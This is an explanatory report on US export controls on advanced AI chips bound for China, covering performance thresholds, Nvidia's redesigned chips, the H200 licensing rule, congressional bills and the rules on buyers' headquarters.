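# US export controls on AI chips and related limits on cloud access, internet connections and employees

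## How US export controls work and how they came to cover AI chips

US export controls are federal rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, who may have them and for what use. Since October 2022 they have covered the chips that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), with China as the main target. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) deal mostly with goods that have both civilian and military uses, while the State Department controls most weapons under separate rules. The AI chip controls were added to this existing system and use its lists, vocabulary and licensing procedure.

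### What an AI chip does, and why it is the thing to restrict

A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer runs text through the model to predict the next piece of text, measures how far the prediction was from the real one, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers in large tables. Most of these operations do not depend on one another, so an AI chip can perform them at the same time on thousands of small arithmetic units. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the chip and determine how fast data reach it.

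By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion pieces of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, so one H100 would need around 475 years. Ten thousand working together without loss would need about 17 days. Running the finished model takes only about two operations per parameter for each piece of text it produces, but a popular service produces text for millions of users all day. So a developer's stock of chips limits how large a model it can train, how many experiments it can run, and how many customers it can serve.

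Data and ideas also matter, but they are hard to control at a border. Anyone can copy a dataset at almost no cost, and researchers publish their methods or take them to their next employer. Chips are easier to control because someone has to manufacture, pay for and ship them, and few companies can make good ones. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and AMD, Google and a few others design most of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the HBM. A government with power over those firms can restrict the world's supply without monitoring every user. Its control is strongest when the chips leave the factory, however, and weakens with each resale. Buyers can also use chips over a network without taking delivery of them.

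### One sale under the EAR

Suppose a server maker in Texas receives an order from a logistics company in Shanghai for twenty servers, each with eight advanced AI chips. The servers are "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), as is everything else in the United States apart from some exclusions, such as published information and goods that other agencies control exclusively. This means that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over the servers, but not necessarily that the sale needs permission. According to BIS's guide for exporters, *Steps for Using the EAR*, that depends on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

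The server maker first classifies its product by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. Since October 2022, 3A090 has covered chips above a set level of performance, and 4A090 has covered computers that contain them. The company may classify the servers itself or ask BIS, which must answer. An honest mistake in classification does not remove the need for a license. Goods not on the list, such as office chairs, are classed as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

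The exporter next checks the destination. For most goods, the exporter takes the reason for control from the list entry and looks up the country in a chart, where an X means the sale needs a license. For AI chips, the regulation itself lists the destinations, often by group. The most important group here is Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China and list Macau separately. The order from Shanghai therefore requires a license, meaning the sale is illegal without BIS permission, even if the buyer is harmless.

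Shipping the servers through Singapore would change nothing, because BIS treats goods in transit as exports to their final destination. If a Singaporean firm bought them and resold them to Shanghai, that would be a "reexport". If the logistics company later passed them to a neighbor, that would be an "in-country transfer". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines both terms, and for these chips each transaction can require its own license. So the controls still apply after the first sale, at least on paper. The EAR also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", but the October 2022 license requirement for AI chips did not cover such releases.

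The server maker still has to check its customer's name against BIS's lists of restricted parties and ask what the servers are for, because some uses, including supercomputers in China, have their own license requirements. Restrictions on users and uses can apply to any item subject to the EAR, even ordinary goods such as the office chair.

Many of these restrictions depend on what the exporter knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" of a circumstance as certainty, near-certainty or "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards or deliberately avoids facts. If the logistics company has no data center and wants delivery to the address of a military institute, the server maker cannot protect itself by not asking. No one, including people who had no part in the original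 sale, may go ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

The company then checks whether the sale qualifies for a License Exception, a standing authorization for certain kinds of trade. If it doesn't, the company applies for a license. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review applications under a license review policy, which BIS sets separately from the license requirement. Under a "presumption of denial," they deny the application unless the applicant shows an unusual reason to approve it, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. BIS can therefore open or close the Chinese market for a chip by changing the review policy, without changing the license requirement.

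If the server maker ships without a license, it faces sanctions under the EAR. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, set criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. It set the maximum civil penalty at the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, which would be $12 million on a $6 million order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also bar a company from exporting, which may be the worse punishment for a hardware maker.

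### The Entity List

The Entity List names companies, research institutes and individuals that US officials judge to be a risk to national security or foreign policy. A committee of several departments decides who goes on it. An exporter needs a license to supply a listed party, often for every item subject to the EAR.

China's supercomputer builders were early targets. In 2015 BIS listed four organizations involved with supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear explosive activities. In 2019 it added five more for their military ties and their work on exascale machines, which perform at least a billion billion operations a second. It added another seven in April 2021 for supporting China's military actors, its military modernization or its weapons programs.

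Such a list covers only the companies it names, so a listed company can buy through a subsidiary or a new firm that isn't listed yet. In September 2025 BIS tried to address part of this problem by extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Two months later it suspended the extension. That suspension ended on November 9, 2026, unless BIS prolonged it. Ownership tests don't catch a buyer with no formal link to a listed company, which is one reason to control exports of a type of chip to a whole country.

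### How US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Most AI chips don't pass through the United States before a server maker installs them. American rules can cover foreign-made goods in two ways. Under the *de minimis* test, a foreign product is subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or more than 10 percent for a few. A chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts, so it can fall outside this test.

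The foreign direct product rule instead depends on how an item was made. It has several versions, and the one for advanced computing has three conditions. First, the item must be of a listed type, such as a 3A090 chip. Second, it must be the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or come from a factory that is, or has a major component that is, the direct product of specified American technology or software. Third, the supplier must have knowledge that the item is going to a destination within the rule's scope, which is now worldwide. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American equipment, so in practice BIS has jurisdiction over almost every AI chip above the thresholds, whoever designed it. Other parts of the EAR determine which sales need a license.

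BIS first applied this rule to the Entity List in May 2020 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It was targeting Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, which until then could still have TSMC make the chips it designed. In October 2022 BIS applied a similar rule to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including the supercomputer builders. For these organizations the rule has no performance threshold, so a foreign factory that uses the specified American technology may need a license to supply them with even a modest chip.

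The controls apply US law far outside the United States, so they depend on foreign companies choosing to comply. Those companies have a strong reason to, because a factory that lost access to American tools and software would struggle to keep making the most advanced chips.

### The October 2022 rule and its purpose

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought these instruments together on October 7, 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put advanced chips and the computers containing them on the control list for China, added the supercomputer restriction, and wrote new foreign direct product rules for both. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and the help Americans may give to advanced chip production in China. Most license applications for the chips faced a presumption of denial. BIS cited urgency as its reason for skipping the usual notice and comment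 on the equipment controls, and it did not wait for allied governments to adopt the same limits.

BIS said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips or develop AI "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. The law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the agency's announcement, which referred to chips "used in military applications".

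The chip controls were wider than that purpose, applying to hospitals and online shops in China as much as to weapons laboratories. BIS made an argument that could also justify this breadth when it explained the limits on American help with chipmaking. It said that under "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defense industry, a supplier often cannot tell which products will end up in military hands. If that is right, controls aimed only at known military users will let some chips reach the military, and a country-wide control is the remedy. But much of the burden falls on buyers who were never the concern if the two sectors are easier to tell apart than BIS supposed.

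Officials also described broader aims. Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. That aim applies to China's whole AI industry, however the technology is used. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise treated denying computing power to adversaries as a matter of geostrategic competition as well as national security. That month, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued on television for selling China enough lower-grade chips that its developers would come to depend on American technology.

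These aims conflict, because a large legal sale of Nvidia chips to a Chinese company sets back a policy of denial but advances a policy of dependence. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo on the resumption of such sales by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes continued Chinese use of American-designed chips as the ostensible long-term goal, but finds that the controls' intended end state is unresolved. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reviews the rules since 2022 and sees a steadier trend in which the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" to keep Chinese-headquartered companies from getting the computing power that frontier AI needs, for civilian as well as military purposes.

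### The steps since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first AI chip controls on October 7, 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS reopened a path for licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100. A further change came in May 2026. A rule on remote access (the use of distant chips over a network) took effect on November 19, 2026 and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. Congress has been working on its own version. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to put three China-focused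 export control measures into the annual defense bill. According to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, House Republicans have since published a text dated December 8, 2026 that would cap chip shipments to China and forbid licenses for the most advanced chips.

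## Performance thresholds and the licensing of chip sales to China

BIS and Congress both sort AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do per second. Companies can sell a chip to most Chinese customers without a license only if it falls below certain TPP thresholds. Nvidia has redesigned its products twice to get under those thresholds. Since 2025, the larger policy changes have come from decisions about individual chips, first the H20 and then the H200.

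### How the rule measures a chip

The formula and the limits are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which BIS reprinted in full in February 2025 in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can theoretically perform each second, in trillions. The TPP formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Datasheet figures already include this doubling, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length.

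Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Most AI chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying speed by bit length cancels the difference. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Many datasheets list a doubled speed that depends on half the numbers being zero ("sparsity"), but the rule uses the ordinary "dense" figure.

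A seller could get under a limit on TPP alone by replacing one big chip with several small ones that the buyer wires together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and dies made with older, flat transistors don't count toward the area. A data center chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

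| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Sales to China need a license under either 3A090.a or 3A090.b, but 3A090.b is less strict because a License Exception can cover its data center chips if the exporter notifies BIS first. 3A090 does not cover chips for other uses, such as gaming cards, if their TPP is below 4,800. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Chips below the 3A090 thresholds can still fall under a less strict entry, 3A991.p. Its threshold was 8 trillion operations per second when BIS created it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

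Nvidia's published specifications give these results for five of its data center chips. The die area for the B200, a chip from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100 and H200, is approximate.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
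| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8,000 |

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is just over the TPP threshold of 4,800 and the density threshold of 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold. Cutting an H100 into five equal parts would give each a TPP of about 3,165, but the density would still be 19.4, so paragraph a would cover every part. The parts would fall outside paragraph a only if there were ten or more, each with a TPP below 1,600, and the buyer would then have to connect ten chips to match one H100.

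A factory that makes chips to a customer's design may not know what it is making. In the February 2025 text, BIS therefore told chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a data center chip, instead of relying on the customer's word alone. They can overcome the presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorized, or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, provided that either the chip factory itself packages it outside China or an approved firm packages it.

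### The A800, the H800 and the H20

Under the original test of October 2022, a chip needed a license only if it met the same 4,800 threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The second limit had a technical reason. The thousands of chips that train a large model together have to keep sending each other intermediate results, and if the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle. BIS could therefore reasonably expect a fast chip with slow links to be a poor tool for training large models.

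Nvidia slowed the links between its chips without reducing their total processing performance (TPP). The A800 was an A100 with its chip-to-chip bandwidth cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its bandwidth cut from 900 to 400. Their TPPs stayed at about 4,992 and 15,824. The H800's TPP was more than three times the control's threshold, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a license because of its slower links. Those links slowed work shared between chips, but engineers could recover some of the lost speed by arranging the computation so that chips exchanged less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

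In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old paragraph with the current paragraphs a and b and dropped the bandwidth condition. Slowing a chip's links to other chips no longer exempted it from the controls, so the A800 and H800 both needed licenses.

Nvidia therefore had to cut arithmetic performance. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100 but with far less of its arithmetic available. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would need a license. Cutting performance without shrinking the die also lowered the density to 2.9, below the 3.2 limit that applies from a TPP of 1,600. Nvidia almost certainly designed the chip to fit these limits. It did the same with the RTX 4090D, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 4,700.

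The H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS had chosen, but its memory was faster than the H100's.

### Why memory bandwidth matters and TPP misses it

A language model writes an answer one small piece of text at a time. For each piece, the chip has to read essentially all the model's parameters from memory, and it does only about two operations with each one. The speed of the answer can therefore depend on how quickly the memory delivers the parameters.

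A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. When the model answers a single user, the chip reads all the parameters for each piece of text it generates. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, so each read takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for each piece, 140 billion operations, takes less than half a millisecond at the chip's 8-bit speed. An H100 finishes the arithmetic in less than a tenth of a millisecond but takes about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters. So the H20 generates about 57 pieces of text a second and the H100 about 48, even though the H100 has almost seven times the TPP.

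This is the H20's best case. A chip serving many users at once can read each parameter once and use it for everyone's next piece of text, so it does less reading per user. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100, so a busy service gets much more out of the H100. But the chip also has to store and reread a record of each user's conversation, and it can't share that reading between users. Memory therefore matters more again when users work with long documents or the model produces long chains of reasoning.

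Training works on many pieces of text at once and depends much more on arithmetic, so TPP is a fair guide to a chip's value for training. TPP was a better guide to a chip's value for AI as a whole in 2022 than it is now. Developers now rely more on models that reason at length before answering, and on training methods in which a model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results, both of which benefit from fast memory.

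### The H20: banned, permitted, unwanted

BIS closed the H20 gap in April 2025 without changing the thresholds. It told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a license for China, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its chip-to-chip bandwidth or a combination of the two. Such a letter lets BIS quickly impose a requirement on a single company, but the requirement does not appear in the 3A090 entry. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 chips and supplies it could no longer use.

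In July 2025 the administration reversed itself and promised Nvidia licenses to sell the H20 in China. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. By then the Chinese government was holding back sales. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to answer questions about security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, down from billions of dollars' worth a quarter before the ban.

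### The H200 rule of January 2026

According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent cut for the US government. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and faster memory, and it was designed for the world market.

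The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chips still need a license, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000, only just fits, and the B200 is far above both. Chipmakers had usually designed products such as the H20 to fit existing rules, but here BIS seems to have set the limits to fit two chips already on sale.

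To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to satisfy a long list of conditions.

- *Supply.* The exporter certifies that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that it won't take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- *Volume.* The total TPP of a product that goes to China and Macau can't exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped for use in the United States since its launch.
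- *Users.* The chips can't go to military, military-intelligence or weapons users, and those users can't get remote access to them either. The exporter has to describe how the Chinese customer will screen its own customers, and must list intended remote users from China and seven other countries.
- *Testing.* An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has to check every shipment there, though it may test a sample of the chips.

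Under the volume condition, if American customers have bought a million H200s, Chinese customers can buy up to 500,000, and the quota grows with every further American purchase. Each product has its own quota, and there is no overall limit across products. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its quota is zero, and Nvidia can't use this route to sell another chip like the H20. BIS expected the rule to add only about 100 license applications a year, but an application can cover a large order.

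The condition on who uses the chips is much harder to check. A US laboratory can measure a chip before it leaves the country, but no comparable body can monitor who uses it in a Chinese data center. The Institute for Security and Technology judged the requirements difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the agency's press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That claim is part of a larger dispute over whether to sell chips to China at all.

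### How the 25 percent tariff works

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government couldn't charge Nvidia 25 percent on chips leaving the country and used a tariff on imports instead. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes how the administration raised the tariff on chips in the same performance range at the same time as the licensing rule. It did so under Section 232, which lets the president impose tariffs on national security grounds.

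The licensing rule effectively routes chips bound for China through the United States, so the import tariff applies even to those made in Taiwan. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, while shipments from abroad still face a presumption of denial. The required laboratory test must also take place in the United States. The importer of an H200 bound for China therefore pays the 25 percent tariff before the chip is tested and exported under its license. Chips that stay in the United States are mostly exempt. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* lists exemptions that support American data centers and start-ups, and concludes that the government has secured a direct financial benefit from the newly approved sales.

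### Beijing's response and the deliveries

Even with a US license, Nvidia can sell chips in China only if China allows them in. On the day BIS released the rule, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, reported that China had approved imports of the chips but also limited them.

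Those two positions are compatible. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that Beijing can approve imports selectively, or require companies to buy Chinese chips in order to buy American ones. That would let China's strongest AI developers use H200s for the work that most needs them while protecting the market for domestic chipmakers. The US quota caps China's purchases, but Beijing can set a lower limit at any time.

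The number of H200s delivered is much less certain than the number permitted. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that US officials had approved small quantities for Chinese customers, but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports. Later orders and approvals don't show how many chips were delivered, since a chip with an American license and a Chinese buyer may still be waiting for import clearance. The number of licensed H200s is therefore an upper limit on deliveries. Actual deliveries could be far lower, since very few H20 sales followed when Washington permitted them.

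### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The H200 decision annoyed members of Congress from both parties, partly because they had no say in it. Within two weeks of Trump's announcement, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Its main mechanism is an oversight process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976, as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) noted in its endorsement.

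Under the bill, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed license for an advanced AI chip at least 30 days before approving it. The notice would name the buyer and the number of chips. BIS would have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work, and that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for Americans or the US lead in total computing power. Congress could stop the sale with a joint resolution. The bill would also cancel existing licenses, and block new ones until the administration submitted a national strategy on the subject.

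The bill covers chips well below the H200. Besides the 3A090 thresholds, it uses memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure, and includes any data center chip with 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The H20, at 4,000, would be covered, and Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) put the start of oversight at the H20's level.

Congress would find it hard to block a sale. A joint resolution has to pass both chambers and then go to the president, whose own administration proposed the license. If he vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The notices would still force the administration to give its reasons in writing, and might deter some applications, but a determined president could keep licensing H200s.

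Later versions of the bill added a flat ban, which doesn't have this weakness. Mast offered one version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House defense bill in June 2026. It created a category of "restricted" chips for which BIS would have to deny every license. A chip would be restricted if its TPP was 21,000 or more, or if its TPP was 1,600 or more and its density 21 or more. The H200, with a density of 19.4, would remain open to licensing, while the B200 would be restricted based on its TPP alone. The density limit seems meant to block the familiar trick of splitting a chip into smaller ones, since half a B200 would have a TPP of only 18,000 but about the same density as the whole.

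The amendment would also restrict any data center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that exceeded the ordinary 3A090 thresholds, so Nvidia could not avoid the restriction by designing a new chip just under 21,000. But it left out the original bill's provisions for a fast vote on a joint resolution, so congressional leaders could let the 30 days run out without holding a vote.

### The defense bill

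Mast's committee approved the original bill in January 2026. In April, the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version, *S. 4456* (U.S. Senate, 2026), with Elizabeth Warren among its Democratic sponsors. Its supporters described it as a defense of the president's policy. FDD Action (2026) said it would write Trump's own ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China into law, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said it codified the controls in the January rule. That framing was shrewd, though the White House had opposed this kind of legislation before. In 2025, with White House backing, Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act, which put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, from the annual defense bill.

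That bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, sets policy for the Pentagon. Congress passes one every year, which makes it attractive for lawmakers to attach measures that might never get a vote of their own. Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Senate Democrats then blocked the draft over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version on July 22 by only 216 votes to 212, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). The chip measures had support in both parties, but the bill was in trouble for other reasons.

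On December 8, House Republicans published a new text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the measures' sudden momentum to a hearing the week before, at which lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips to China. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had already agreed to include the three measures in the bill.

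Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the ban on Blackwell-class sales would last 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Business Times wrote "at least 18 months", which may be more accurate. Mast's June amendment had no end date for the ban but allowed BIS to change the technical limits after a waiting period. If the December text works the same way, BIS could change the limits after 18 months at the earliest, and Blackwell sales would not resume automatically.

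As of December 9, 2026, the bill had not passed, but the House could vote on it that week. It would then still need Senate approval and the president's signature. Until it becomes law, the January rule governs sales to China, and BIS could drop its presumption of denial for Blackwell chips as quickly as it did for the H200.

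## Licenses based on the buyer's headquarters and location

A Chinese company that wants advanced chips can install them outside China. For example, it can set up a subsidiary in Malaysia, build a data center there, and order servers containing the chips for delivery to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Since 2023, BIS has tried to stop this with license requirements that depend on who owns the buyer. In November 2026, it added a license requirement for most buyers in Malaysia and four other countries, regardless of who owns the buyer.

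### A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia

The October 2022 rule controlled chips mainly by destination. Suppose a cloud company with headquarters in Hangzhou wanted a thousand H100s in early 2023. Shipping them to Hangzhou required a license, which BIS would almost certainly have refused. But the company's Malaysian subsidiary could generally buy them without a license, because Malaysia was not a listed destination. The chips would stay in Malaysia, and engineers in Hangzhou would use them over the internet. The sale was legal even if the exporter knew who owned the subsidiary, as long as the buyer was not on the Entity List and did not plan a prohibited use.

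BIS closed this route in its October 2023 revision. From November 17, 2023, exporters needed a license to supply a controlled chip anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists this requirement among the measures against circumvention.

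The test depends on where a company is headquartered, not where it is registered, so it still covers the many Chinese internet groups, including Alibaba, whose parent companies are registered in the Cayman Islands. It also applies when ownership is indirect. If the Hangzhou company owns the Johor data center through a Singaporean holding company, the ultimate parent is still in Hangzhou. A Malaysian distributor that already has the chips also needs a license to sell them to the Malaysian subsidiary, because the rule covers reexports and transfers within a country.

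BIS added the headquarters rule without removing the destination rule, so an American company still needs a license to send chips to its own office in Shanghai. In the same revision, BIS extended the destination rule to most countries in two other groups, D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Malaysia and Singapore were in neither group, so companies there could buy freely if their owners weren't Chinese. A Malaysian firm with Malaysian owners could buy a thousand H100s and rent them to the company in Hangzhou. It could also secretly ship them on to China, which was illegal but hard to detect. And if Chinese founders actually moved their company's headquarters to Singapore, the test might not cover it.

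### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended chip licensing worldwide. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists the main parts of what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule: a global license requirement for the more powerful chips (3A090.a) and the computers containing them (4A090.a), three new License Exceptions, new authorizations for data centers, and a control on AI models. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15.

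BIS sorted the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers. The first was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. One of the new exceptions let companies headquartered in this tier buy any number of chips for use within it. The third tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS continued to presume it would deny license applications. All other countries, including Malaysia, Brazil, Switzerland, Israel and Poland, were in the middle tier.

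Sales to the middle tier needed a license. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap, and then deny further applications. The cap for each country was 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country that signed an agreement on security with the US government could double its cap.

Some purchases didn't count toward the cap. A second exception let each buyer take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without a license. A middle-tier company that passed BIS's security checks could build much larger data centers, with up to about 320,000 chips over two years. Cloud companies from the first tier could also get a general approval to build abroad, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least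 half of theirs in the United States. (The third exception was for manufacturers moving chips between countries during production.)

These percentage limits show that BIS wanted to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, as well as keep chips from China. An American cloud company with no Chinese customers would have exceeded them by building too much in Malaysia.

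The Diffusion Rule also controlled model weights, the parameters of a trained model. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives, so anyone who copies them gets the result of months of training without needing the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* limited the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", which excluded models with published weights because anyone can already download those. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, about 17 times as many as in the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters.

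Chipmakers, cloud companies and several governments in the middle tier objected to the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the compliance dates, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. But BIS did not remove the rule from the regulations, and it took 18 months to publish a replacement.

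### Whether the headquarters rule lapsed

Until January 2025, the headquarters requirement had its own paragraph in the regulations. The Diffusion Rule then required a license to export 3A090.a chips to any country, which made a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers redundant. BIS therefore moved the headquarters requirement for these chips into the new worldwide license requirement, in a different part of the regulations. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement. This created a legal problem that BIS may not have noticed at the time, because the worldwide requirement now included the headquarters requirement.

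Some exporters could read this to mean that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary no longer needed a license for the best chips, because the only requirement that still applied to it was one BIS had promised not to enforce. But BIS had left the headquarters requirement for the weaker 3A090.b chips in its old place, so this reading has the odd result that the subsidiary would have needed a license for a mid-range chip but not for a Blackwell.

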